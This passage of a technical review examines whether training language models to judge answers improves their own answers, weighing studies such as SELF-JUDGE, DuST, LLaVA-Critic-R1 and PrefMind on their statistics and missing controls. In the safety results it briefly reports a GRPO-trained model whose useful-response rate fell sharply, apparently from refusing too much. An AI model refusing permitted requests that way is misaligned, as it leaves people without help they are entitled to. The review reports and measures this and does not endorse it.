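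On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the supervised model won about 199 times and the JSFT model about 163. If each model's wins varied independently, that gap would be a little over two standard errors. The supervised model also scored higher on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn questions, averaging 4.63 against 4.19. The judgment questions therefore probably did some harm on this dataset, but measuring how much would require repeated training runs.

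Lee and colleagues claim that JSFT improves the model's answers, citing a rise in win rate from 5.78% to 20.26% between two JSFT models. Both models trained on judgment questions, but only the better one also had the extra answers to imitate, so the rise is evidence for the value of the extra answers, not the judgment questions. Nor does the gap between 5.78% and the supervised model's 24.75% show that judgment questions cause a 19-point loss, since the supervised model had the extra answers too. The larger 13B JSFT model doesn't support the claim either. It won 24.00%, slightly less than the 7B model trained only to answer, and there is no supervised 13B model to compare it with.

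On UltraFeedback, the supervised model won 68.99% of comparisons and the plain JSFT model won 67.4%. That difference is about 13 questions out of 805, too small to distinguish from chance. The version with rationales won 65.7%, and the version with principles won 59.3%, about 78 fewer questions than the supervised model. Better judging did not go with better answers on this dataset, since the plain version was the least accurate judge of the three JSFT models but gave the best answers.

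We can't tell from these figures how much of the loss reflects shorter answers. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge, and Lee and colleagues note that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Training on many one-letter targets might make a model write less. They report answer lengths only after self-training, so the starting models may have given worse answers, shorter ones, or both.

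### The balance between the two tasks

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of the version with principles to an imbalance between the tasks, and the dataset counts make this plausible. The judgment figures below count both orders of every pair, and the last column compares each model with the supervised model for the same dataset.

| JSFT mixture | Answers | Judgment questions | Answers as share of examples | Change in AlpacaEval wins |
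|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 65,842 | 87,670 | 43% | −4.5 points |
| UltraFeedback, plain | 57,569 | 114,532 | 33% | −1.6 points |
| UltraFeedback, principles | 57,569 | 405,774 | 12% | −9.7 points |
| UltraFeedback, principles and rationales | 57,569 | Up to 405,774 | At least 12% | −3.3 points |

The version with principles trains on about seven judgment questions for every answer. A batch of 128 examples contains 16 answers on average, compared with 43 in the plain version. Training also takes about 3,600 steps rather than 1,340, and most of the additional examples are judgment questions.

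Zangooei and colleagues derive a formula that shows how the proportions can matter. They approximate two losses as quadratic functions and find the weights that minimise their weighted sum. They apply it to two formats of judging, but the derivation works for any two losses. For answering ($a$) and judging ($j$), it gives

$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \big(wH_a + (1-w)H_j\big)^{-1}\big(wH_a\theta_a^* + (1-w)H_j\theta_j^*\big).$$

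Here $w$ is the share of the total loss that comes from answering, $\theta_a^*$ is the best set of weights for answering alone, and $H_a$ is the curvature of the answering loss, or how steeply it rises as the weights move away from $\theta_a^*$. The terms $\theta_j^*$ and $H_j$ are defined the same way for judging. The result is an average of the two best sets of weights, and each counts for more in the directions where its loss is more sharply curved.

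Suppose the best value of a single weight is 0 for answering and 1 for judging, and the answering loss is ten times as sharply curved. If answers contribute a third of the loss, which is their share of the examples in the plain version, the weight settles at about 0.17. If they contribute an eighth, as in the version with principles, it settles at about 0.41. The damage to answering grows with the square of the weight's distance from 0, so it is about six times as large in the second case. Real training is less simple, because one epoch may not reach the minimum and the one-letter targets may contribute much less to the loss than their number suggests.

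Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the version with rationales has a similar ratio of questions to answers and lost only 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that a rationale makes the target of a judgment question more like an ordinary answer. The rationales might also help simply as examples of writing, since GPT-4 wrote them. To separate these explanations, one could cut the number of principle questions to match the plain version, or train on GPT-4's rationales without the verdicts. Lee and colleagues report neither experiment.

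### Judgments with written reasoning

In other studies, the judgment examples contain much more text than a letter. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, with or without 1,630 evaluation examples. In each evaluation example, the model reads one answer, writes a justification and gives a score out of five. The model trained only on the answers wrote the justifications, so Yuan and colleagues did not need a stronger model to write the evaluations. They kept its evaluations when the scores ranked the answers as humans had, and discarded some of those with the most common score, four.

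Adding evaluation examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings of pairs from 65.1% to 78.7%. But some of this gain may come from practice with the task and its scoring scale. The model trained without these examples was very sensitive to the wording of the question, and its agreement was only 26.6% with a different five-point scale. It also often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were mostly fours. Using the same number of new prompts for each model, Yuan and colleagues got 541 usable preference pairs from this one for the first round of self-training, compared with 3,964 from the model trained with evaluation examples.

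Adding evaluation examples barely changed the quality of the model's answers. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with them 30.5% of the time and the model trained without them 30.9% of the time, a difference of about one prompt, and the rest were ties. On MT-Bench, the model scored 6.78 with the examples and 6.85 without them. Yuan and colleagues call this a positive result because they wanted to add a judge without damaging the generator. They used about one evaluation example for every two answers, a far smaller proportion than in SELF-JUDGE, which may be why they saw no clear harm.

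They suggest that the evaluation examples had little effect on the answers because these examples are so different from the ordinary instructions. In a two-dimensional map of the data, the two groups lie apart. This is weak evidence, because such maps can distort distances and text that looks different can still affect the same skills.

One result from Yuan and colleagues suggests that adding evaluations to the training data affected how well the model answered questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the original Llama 2 model scored 56.80%. Training on answers alone lowered this to 50.72%, while training on answers and evaluations raised it to 60.27%. Scores on most of the other benchmarks changed by less than two points. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss the GSM8K difference, which comes from a single pair of models. Perhaps writing a justification before a score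 helped the model to keep working through problems before answering. The MT-Bench results don't clearly support that explanation, since the mathematics score hardly changed and the reasoning score fell from 5.30 to 4.35, but each of those categories has only ten questions.

Zhang and colleagues found clearer signs that judgment examples improve generation. When they added verification examples with written reasoning to a generator's training data, its Pass@N improved. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ sampled solutions is correct. It doesn't depend on the model's own verdicts, so the improvement does look like transfer from judging to answering.

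It may be a special case, though. A rationale for a mathematics problem checks the solution step by step and often includes the correct calculation where a step is wrong. A model that learns to produce such text is also learning to solve the problem. For the grade-school problems, the rationales were written by a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was given a correct solution, and the models trained on them were from the smaller Gemma family. Some of the benefit could therefore come from additional worked mathematics by a stronger model, which is absent when the judgment is only a letter indicating the more helpful of two answers.

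Yu and colleagues make the broadest claim, that training a model to judge improves its general abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base on about four judgment examples for every ordinary one, then applied DPO to pairs of judgments, one right and one wrong, on questions where GPT-4o was unreliable. The resulting model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, the benchmark for judges, compared with 87.0 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the developer's general-purpose version of the same base model.

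Yu and colleagues did measure generation, and RISE-Judge performed about as well as the Instruct model. It scored 8.89 against 8.82 on the first turn of MT-Bench, and 7.31 against 7.41 on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language answers. Over seven benchmarks, it averaged 83.4 against 83.1. These results are good evidence that a model fine-tuned mostly on judgments can still answer well, but much weaker evidence that the judgments improved its answers. The base model already had most of the knowledge that several of these benchmarks test, and the ordinary examples in the mixture taught it to hold a conversation. To measure what the judgments added, Yu and colleagues would have needed to train the same base model on the ordinary examples alone.

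In one ablation, they applied only the second stage, DPO on judgments, to the Instruct model, which raised its RewardBench score from 87.0 to 91.8. Comparing the model's answers before and after would have been a cleaner test of how practice at judging affects a model that can already answer well, but they evaluated the ablation only on RewardBench. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains models on verification alone, using reinforcement learning.

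## Does learning only to judge improve a model's own answers?

A model trained only on verification has no good answers to imitate, so any improvement in its own answers must come from judging or from something it does while judging. Training only on verification is therefore a cleaner test of transfer than the supervised mixtures, which always combined judgment examples with answers.

Reinforcement learning also changes what the model practises. The model writes its own reasoning and verdict, rather than learning from a supplied judgment, and gets a reward if the verdict matches the label. Several groups have trained models this way on code, mathematics and questions about images. In most cases, the models' own answers improved by a few points, whereas training on one-letter verdicts in JSFT had brought no gain. It is much less clear why the answers improve.

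In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), existing models that scored higher at generation were also better at judging outcomes (a correlation of 0.63). This is weak evidence that learning to judge improves a model's own answers, because a correlation can't show that one skill produced the other.

### Ranking the model's own programs

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, trained models to rank computer programs that the same models had written. They call the method DuST, for "dual self-training", but it isn't self-training in the sense used so far, because the labels come from running the programs rather than from the model's verdicts.

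The untrained model first writes 64 programs for each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests. Jiao and colleagues then split the programs into groups of four and keep the groups with at least one correct and one incorrect program. For their main model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, this leaves about 37,000 groups.

During training, the model reads a problem and its four programs, reasons about them if it likes, and writes a ranking from best to worst. The reward is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the ranking puts in the right order:

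$$R = \frac{k}{c \times w}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct programs in the group and $w$ is the number of incorrect ones, so there are $c \times w$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. The ranking puts the correct program higher in $k$ of those pairs.

Suppose programs 1 and 3 are correct and programs 2 and 4 are not. The model should rank each correct program above each incorrect one, which gives four pairs to order. The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 misorders only programs 2 and 3, so the reward is 3/4. A random order would earn 1/2 on average, and an output with no valid ranking earns −1. In 57% of the groups, three of the four programs are correct, and the reward depends only on how low the model ranks the incorrect one.

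GRPO samples eight rankings for each group and makes the better ones more likely. The programs stay fixed, so the model never gets a reward for writing one. Jiao and colleagues tested both writing and ranking programs on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from early 2025. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that are correct. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is a ranking score out of 100 that gives more credit for correct programs near the top.

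| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | NDCG before | NDCG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7 | 65.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8 | 49.1 | 60.5 | 63.0 |

All four models also scored 0.5 to 3.4 points higher at writing programs on an older version of the benchmark. Jiao and colleagues claim gains for five models, but their results tables leave out the fifth, Qwen3-14B.

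A gain of 3.1 points on 131 problems is about four problems. The tables also allow an estimate of the noise, because Jiao and colleagues paired each untrained generator first with the untrained judge and then with the trained one, and reported its pass@1 both times. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 45.8 the first time and 47.0 the second, with no change to the generator. So Qwen3-30B-Instruct's gains of 1.4 and 0.5 points could easily be chance. The other gains are larger, and all eight comparisons are unlikely to show gains by luck alone. The transfer is probably real, perhaps two or three points.

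The model's judging improved by less than the 6.2-point gain in NDCG. The trained model scored 76.3 when ranking its own new programs but 73.7 when ranking the untrained model's programs. So 3.6 points of the gain come from better judging of the old programs, and the other 2.6 probably come from the new programs being easier to rank, since more of them are correct.

Jiao and colleagues also compared DuST with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, in which the model writes programs and gets a reward for each one that passes. In this comparison, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 to 67.1 and DuST raised it to 68.3. They argue that DuST did better because a group of four programs offers three or four comparisons, while a pass or fail gives one bit of feedback about one program. This may be right, but the 1.2-point difference is no bigger than the gap between two measurements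 of the same untrained model. A safer but still surprising conclusion is that learning to rank programs improved the model's ability to write them about as much as training it to write them did.

The older programs seem to have worked at least as well as fresh ones. When the model ranked programs written by its current version, pass@1 reached only 67.2. Jiao and colleagues suggest that for a hard problem, the stored pool of 64 programs is more likely to contain both successes and failures, whereas a few fresh samples might all fail. Alternating between writing and ranking gave 66.9, and training became unstable.

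DuST is not compared with DPO on the same correct and incorrect programs, which would use the same test results without any judging. If DPO did as well, the benefit would come from the labelled programs, not specifically from having the model rank them.

### Imitating verdicts instead of earning them

Jiao and colleagues make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning causes the skill to transfer from judging to generation. Their evidence is a supervised run that trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the same ranking questions to imitate perfect rankings from the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Its NDCG rose from 70.1 to 73.6, but its pass@1 stayed at 65.4.

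That 73.6 nearly matches the DuST judge's score of 73.7 on the untrained model's programs. Both judges also raised accuracy to 70.4% when they picked one program out of four. Imitation and reinforcement learning therefore seem to have produced equally good judges, but only one of the two models got better at writing programs. This means that skill at judging isn't enough to improve generation, and that how the model acquired the skill, or what else it learned in the process, must matter too.

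This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the two runs differ in several other ways. The supervised run used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times DuST's. It trained on another model's output, while DuST trained on the model's own. It also included only perfect rankings, while GRPO makes good rankings more likely and bad ones less likely. Large updates towards another model's text can damage a model's existing skills, so pass@1 might have stayed the same because this damage cancelled out a real gain.

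It is also not entirely clear what the supervised model imitated. Jiao and colleagues call the targets "teacher rankings" and don't say whether these included the larger model's reasoning. If the targets were only a few numbers, such as "2, 4, 1, 3", then the supervised run resembles JSFT, with its one-letter targets, and the lack of transfer is what one would expect from JSFT. If the targets included pages of reasoning about the programs, the lack of transfer is more surprising.

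The obvious control is to have the model write many rankings, keep the correct ones, and train it to imitate them at the lower learning rate. *Self-Taught Evaluators* trains its judge in much the same way. If pass@1 rose, the benefit would come from training on the model's own reasoning, and reinforcement learning would be one of several ways to get it. Jiao and colleagues did try GRPO after the supervised stage, and pass@1 reached 66.9, less than with GRPO alone. They think the supervised stage limits the model's later exploration, but lasting damage from that stage could also explain the lower score. They acknowledge that the mechanism is only partly understood.

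Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 40,000 examples, each with an image, a question, two responses from other models, and a label from a person or a GPT model marking the better response or a tie. They trained one version to imitate the judgments, including explanations that GPT had written, and another with GRPO, using only the labels. Averaged over 22 benchmarks that test answering, the original model scored 52.8 after imitation training and 56.4 after GRPO, compared with 53.4 before either.

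Supervised training failed to teach judging here, so this isn't a second case of its failing to transfer. The imitating version averaged 62.0 on two benchmarks for judges, barely above the untrained model's 61.3, so it had hardly any new judging skill to carry over. The GRPO version reached 68.1. Imitating GPT's explanations evidently did change the model's answers, which improved on some reasoning tasks (from 22.1 to 29.3 on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures) and got worse on general questions about images.

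Imitation can also improve generation with the right kind of text, as it seems to have done with the step-by-step checks that Zhang and colleagues used for mathematics. The results so far therefore fit better with the idea that the reasoning before the verdict matters most than with a split between supervised training that fails and reinforcement learning that works. A model that practises working through problems improves more than one that learns only to output a letter or a ranking, which gains little.

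### Checking an answer by solving the problem

If that is right, some of the transfer may come from ordinary practice at solving problems. A model judging whether 42 is the answer to a mathematics problem can solve the problem itself and compare answers.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a model attempts mathematics problems from a public dataset, and a program compares each final answer with a reference answer. The model then receives a problem with one of its attempted answers and has to output whether the answer is correct. It is rewarded only for correct verdicts. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because otherwise the model could do well early in training by calling every answer wrong. The method also drops problems on which every attempt failed.

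In the paper's formal description, the judge's input is the problem and the answer, without the reasoning that led to the answer. If that is literally what the model sees, it has few errors in reasoning to look for, and solving the problem again is the natural way to check. Suppose it does this and its own solution is right with probability $q$. When the given answer is correct, it reaches the right verdict with probability $q$. When the given answer is wrong, it reaches the right verdict unless it makes the same mistake itself, with probability $m$. Since half the given answers are correct, its verdicts are right with probability

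$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - m) = \frac{1 + q - m}{2}.$$

If $m$ is 0.1, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 75%. GRPO would then favour better problem-solving, even though the reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct.

This would still count as transfer, but the model would simply have got better at solving problems by practising solving them, with a slightly indirect reward. The result would also apply to fewer tasks. A model can't calculate which of two replies to a grieving friend is kinder, so judging such replies wouldn't give it this kind of practice.

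The experiments trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 1,000 steps each, either on verdicts or on answers. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens each model wrote per problem.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained on answers | Accuracy, trained on verdicts | Tokens, trained on answers | Tokens, trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
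| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training on verdicts did about as well as training on answers, but the comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. If the untrained models already scored nearly as well, both kinds of training did little, and the similar scores are weak evidence that learning to judge improves a model's answers.

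A separate test of majority voting on four of the six benchmarks partly answers this question for the smallest model. Its scores on the four average 23.1% before training, 23.4% after training on answers and 25.1% after training on verdicts. Training on verdicts therefore seems to have added about two points, and training on answers almost nothing. This is mild evidence that learning to judge transfers to answering, but it also means that being "as good as generation training" took almost no improvement at this size. The paper gives no such figures for the two larger models, so the size of their gains, if any, is unknown.

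The 7B model wrote a quarter as many tokens per problem after training on verdicts as after training on answers. The paper's explanation is that a model that has learned to check itself does less needless rechecking. But reinforcement learning on answers often makes models write more, and the untrained model's token count is also missing, so we can't tell whether training on verdicts shortened the solutions or training on answers lengthened them.

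A further experiment does include the untrained 7B model, and it gives the best evidence that training on verdicts taught something besides problem-solving. Researchers took that model's solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 cut them off partway and insert mistakes, and asked different models to continue. The model trained on verdicts recovered from the mistakes more often than the untrained model did, while the model trained on answers hardly improved on the untrained one. Recovering from mistakes is closer to what one would hope a model learns from judging. Still, a model that solves the problem afresh will also notice when the earlier steps differ from its own, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate judging from problem-solving.

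Training on verdicts made the models better judges. When they judged another model's solutions, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% and the 7B model's from 64.5% to 69.5%. Training the 7B model on answers instead worked nearly as well, giving 68.8%, which conflicts with the paper's claim that learning to generate doesn't improve verification.

Alternating between the two tasks gave the best results for the 1.5B and 7B models, with averages of 22.7% and 40.3%. For the 3B model, it gave 29.4%, no better than training on verdicts alone. Every run had the same number of steps, so the gains didn't come from longer training, although generating the verification data takes additional computation.

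The DuST models may have practised solving problems as well as judging. They could write up to about 32,000 tokens before ranking the programs, which is enough to work out an algorithm and check which programs implement it. But because they saw complete programs, they could also look for faults without writing their own solution.

An ablation by Jiao and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation. They rewarded one version of the model only when the program it ranked first was correct. This version saw the same problems as the others, had the same room to reason, and learned to rank about as well. But its pass@1 stayed between 65 and 66, while the versions rewarded for the whole ranking reached about 68. If working through the problems were all that mattered, one would expect more similar gains.

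However, the reward for the top choice is a much weaker signal. Given the mix of groups in the main model's data, a random choice is correct about 60% of the time, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all eight sampled rankings put a correct program first. This version may therefore have learned less from the same training.

A direct test would be to train the model with the same reward but make it rank the programs without reasoning first. If pass@1 still rose, hidden problem-solving couldn't explain much of the gain.

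### How much is the output format?

Reinforcement learning on judgments usually trains a format as well. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, the model has to write its reasoning between two markers and then put its verdict in a box. The reward is

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}},$$

where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form. Thinking before answering helps with many questions, and a model could pick up that habit from judging without learning anything about what makes an answer good.

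Wang and colleagues tested this with the most useful control in this group of studies. They prompted the untrained model to think first, and they also trained a version with GRPO on the same examples, rewarding only format. The table separates the benchmarks that test answering from the two that test judging. The answering averages come from the individual benchmark scores.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Answering (22 benchmarks) | Judging (2 benchmarks) |
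|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Untrained, with a prompt to think first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Trained on format only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Trained on format and preferences | 56.4 | 68.1 |

Thinking first and learning the format together explain about 0.6 points of the 3.0-point gain. The other 2.4 points need the preference labels. (Wang and colleagues advertise an average gain of 5.7%, but this is a relative figure. Their overall average rises from 54.28 to 57.38, and it includes the two judging benchmarks.)

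The share of the gain that comes from format training depends on the kind of question. On reasoning about images, the score rises from 42.1 to 43.9 with format training and to 45.8 with preference training, so format accounts for about half the gain. On general questions about images, thinking first lowers the score from 58.6 to 57.4, and format training doesn't help, but preference training raises it to 60.7. Wang and colleagues think this is because a judge has to look carefully at the image to see which response describes something that isn't there. That explanation seems plausible and fits where the gains appear.

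The control is imperfect because the format-only version may have had much less effective training than the full version. A model can learn a format quickly, and once all its outputs have the right form, they get the same reward and GRPO stops changing the weights. Random preference labels would make a tougher control. Different verdicts would still get different rewards, so the model would keep updating, but the labels would contain no information about the answers. If training on random labels also raised the scores, it would be hard to attribute the gains to learning to judge.

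The labels themselves may also contribute to the improvement. Many of the labels on the 40,000 response pairs came from GPT-based annotators, so the model was partly learning a stronger model's judgments. A label contains much less information than a written explanation, but it may still have given the model information about images and answers that it lacked before training. A version trained by reinforcement learning on 70,000 ordinary questions with known answers averaged 56.7 on the same 22 benchmarks, only slightly more than the judge's 56.4. Training that version further on the judging data raised its average to 57.5, so the judging data seems to have added something to ordinary training. Mixing both datasets in a single run gave 55.5, lower than training on either dataset alone.

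Judging and answering both improved for roughly the first 200 training steps. Answer quality peaked around step 350 and then declined, while the judging scores fluctuated.

The largest gains in Wang and colleagues' results come from self-selection. The trained model wrote 128 answers to each question from five benchmarks and picked one by knockout tournament. Its average score was 64.0, compared with 54.9 for single answers. When the untrained model judged the same answers, the average was 59.4, and a majority vote reached 58.3. Training therefore made the model a much better judge of its own answers, though using this ability requires 128 answers and 127 comparisons per question. None of this gain is transfer from judging to answering, since single answers still score 54.9.

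### Judging preferences instead of correct answers

Most of these gains are in correctness, and hardly any are in alignment. DuST measures whether programs pass tests, and *Learning to Self-Verify* measures whether mathematical answers match a reference. Jiao and colleagues warn that their results apply to tasks where software can check the answer and may not extend to open-ended writing or dialogue. Wang and colleagues trained on preferences, but most of their benchmarks also have correct answers. One exception is MMHal, which measures invented details in answers about images, and its score rose only from 3.80 to 3.86.

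Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, come closer to measuring alignment. They used 39,369 pairs of responses to questions about images, labeled for helpfulness or safety, and tested the results on open-ended conversation and safety. Their method, PrefMind, separately trains two copies of the same model, called the Generator and the Critic. The Critic compares two responses and writes a critique. The Generator reads the critique but not the Critic's choice, writes its own critique, and chooses a response. The Critic then reads the Generator's critique and chooses again. Both get rewards for matching the label, with a bonus if the Critic changes from a wrong choice to the correct one after the discussion and a penalty if it changes from the correct choice to the wrong one.

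If the Generator's choice and the Critic's final choice are both correct, the Generator writes an improved version of the better response. The Critic compares the two versions without labels showing which is which, and the Generator gets a reward if the Critic picks the new one. Because this step also trains the Generator to write, PrefMind doesn't test the effect of learning *only* to judge. By default, three quarters of the weight in the Generator's training objective goes to writing responses and one quarter to judging.

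The table below shows the Generator's gains. The judging column is the average over seven sets of preference pairs, and the response column is the average of eight benchmark scores.

| Model size | Gain in judging (points) | Gain in responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| 4B | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 8B | 4.8 | 3.5 |

The model size with by far the largest gain in judging has one of the two smallest gains in responses. When Zou and colleagues gave judging half the weight instead of a quarter, the 4B Generator judged about 1.5 points more accurately, but its responses improved less. These results are what one would expect if the responses improved mostly because of the reward for writing, rather than because of better judging.

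Training the Generator with a reward only for writing would help show how much learning to judge contributes, but Zou and colleagues report no such run. They did try a version in which the Generator still learned to judge but wrote its responses from the question alone, without the discussion or the better response to start from. Its gains were smaller, at 1.8, 2.1 and 1.8 points for the three sizes. The discussion and the better starting response therefore probably help, especially at 8B. But all these versions include training on judgments, so how much that training contributes is still unknown.

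The safety results are mixed. The 8B Generator's score on MM-SafetyBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests that come with images, rose from 55.9 to 69.4. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it further, to 73.9, but the rate of useful responses on another safety benchmark fell from 87.4% to 54.1%, probably because the model refused too much. PrefMind's rate on that benchmark was 86.2%. The 2B Generator got worse at telling from an image whether a request was safe, dropping from 61.0% to 55.7%.

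Zou and colleagues also trained a single 4B model to fill both roles, which is closer to judge-augmented fine-tuning than their main design. In the Generator's role, it chose the better response 72.5% of the time, almost as often as the separate Generator (72.7%) and more often than the untrained model (69.3%). But its responses improved by only 0.42 points, compared with 2.43 for the separate Generator, even though its training included a reward for writing better responses.

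## Are good generators also good judges?

Models that write better answers are usually better judges too, but training a model to judge may do little for its answers. Both can be true because "good generators are good judges" has several meanings. It can mean that the two skills go together across models, or that a single model approves of its own answers. The meaning that matters for transfer is that training a model to improve in one role also improves it in the other.

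### Stronger models tend to be better at both

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models twice, with GPT-4o supplying the correct verdicts both times. To rank the generators, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 model and counted the wins. To rank the judges, each model read pairs of answers that GPT-4o had already compared. Its score was Cohen's kappa, which measures how often its choices matched GPT-4o's beyond what chance would produce. The correlation between the two rankings is the *generation-evaluation consistency*:

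$$c = \text{Spearman}\big(R^{(g)}, R^{(e)}\big).$$

Here $R^{(g)}$ is the ranking by generation and $R^{(e)}$ the ranking by judging. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical instructions, 0.94 on the more varied WildBench, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every pair in both orders and computed these figures after discarding the pairs where its verdict changed, which removed 51% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 58% of those from AlpacaEval. Without this filter, the correlations fall to 0.79 on Arena-Hard and 0.74 on AlpacaEval. The filter is reasonable, since a verdict that changes with the order of the answers is close to a guess, but the high correlations therefore apply to clear-cut pairs. Replacing GPT-4o with a weaker model also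 generally lowered the correlation, although Llama-3-70B still gave about 0.9 on Arena-Hard.

Liu and colleagues used this result to build AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models only by how well they judge 2,671 fixed pairs of answers, so nobody has to grade a new model's own answers. Over 23 models, the rankings from its two versions correlate at 0.86 and 0.89 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. So the link between judging and generating doesn't depend on GPT-4o grading both. But IFEval, which doesn't test judgment, correlates at 0.92. It uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length, so quite different tests seem to rank these models similarly.

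Much of the correlation also comes from mixing very strong and very weak models. The rank correlation between generating and judging, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published Arena-Hard scores, is about 0.89 across all 23 models but only about 0.36 among the 12 best generators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second at generating and tenth at judging. Correlations tend to shrink when the range narrows, and 12 models are a small sample. Still, if one good model writes slightly better than another, that is only weak evidence that it is also the better judge.

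### Why the correlation doesn't establish transfer

A larger model with better training data knows more chemistry and follows instructions more closely, which helps it both to write answers and to judge them. Suppose that model $i$ has general capability $g_i$, and that its skills at generating and judging are

$$G_i = g_i + a_i, \qquad J_i = g_i + b_i,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are separate talents for the two tasks, unrelated to each other and to $g_i$. If $g$ has a variance of 9 across models, and $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1, the correlation between $G$ and $J$ is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. Now someone fine-tunes one of these models on judgment examples and raises its $b_i$. It becomes a better judge, and its answers stay exactly as they were.

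The same 0.9 would also be compatible with complete transfer, so only a training experiment can tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model as a judge could raise its AlignEval rank without making it meaningfully more aligned, and they leave open whether the consistency holds during training. The supervised runs described earlier, in which only the judging improved, suggest it often doesn't.

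### Question by question, the link is weaker

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether 11 judges were reliable on the questions they could answer themselves. They used 21 tasks, 17 of which are multiple-choice or mathematics. Each judge answered a question and separately decided whether another model's answer to it was correct. When accuracy was averaged over a dataset, the models that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, as Liu and colleagues would expect.

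Each judge also did better on the questions it had answered correctly, partly because the judges approved too many answers. They over-approved by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, so they did well whenever the answer they were judging was correct. Correct answers came disproportionately from easy questions, which the judge could usually answer too, so even a judge that approved everything would do better on the questions it had answered correctly.

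To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues computed a partial correlation for each judge. Let $G$ be 1 if the judge answers a question correctly, $J$ be 1 if its verdict is right, and $A$ be 1 if the answer it is judging is correct. With $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two of these,

$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

On three representative datasets, this gives 33 correlations, of which 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of generating ability. This goes too far, because on MMLU-Pro, their largest test, with 1,400 questions, the correlation was weak but positive for all 11 judges, ranging from 0.13 to 0.29.

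Answering and judging accuracy can be strongly correlated across models even when they are only weakly correlated across questions within each model. For example, three models might answer correctly 50%, 70% and 90% of the time and judge correctly at the same rates. If whether a model answers a question correctly is independent of whether it judges that question correctly, the correlation within each model is zero, but the models still rank in the same order on both tasks.

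The tasks also differ in ways that would lower Lin and colleagues' figures. Their judges label a single answer correct or incorrect, so a judge can fall into approving everything, which is impossible when it must choose between two answers. Lin and colleagues also keep the difficult cases, while Liu and colleagues filter out pairs on which GPT-4o gives inconsistent verdicts.

Lin and colleagues then showed each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5. But the procedure almost guarantees this. If a judge approves all answers that match its own and no others, it will accept a correct answer only if its own answer was correct. The higher correlation therefore isn't evidence of a hidden connection between generating and judging. The reference can also mislead a judge, since one that has worked out 11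 when the answer is 17 will reject a correct 17. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved judging only for models that got more than about half the questions right themselves.

### When a model rejects its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example. Researchers call this kind of disagreement the *generator-validator gap*, where "validator" means the judge.

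Li and colleagues measure how often a model's judgments agree with its own answers. They sometimes ask the generator for a deliberately wrong answer, which a consistent judge should reject. If they asked only for correct answers, a judge that always said "True" would get a perfect score. In other tasks, they put two answers in random order and ask the judge to pick the one that the generator offered as better. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and GPT-3.5 79%.

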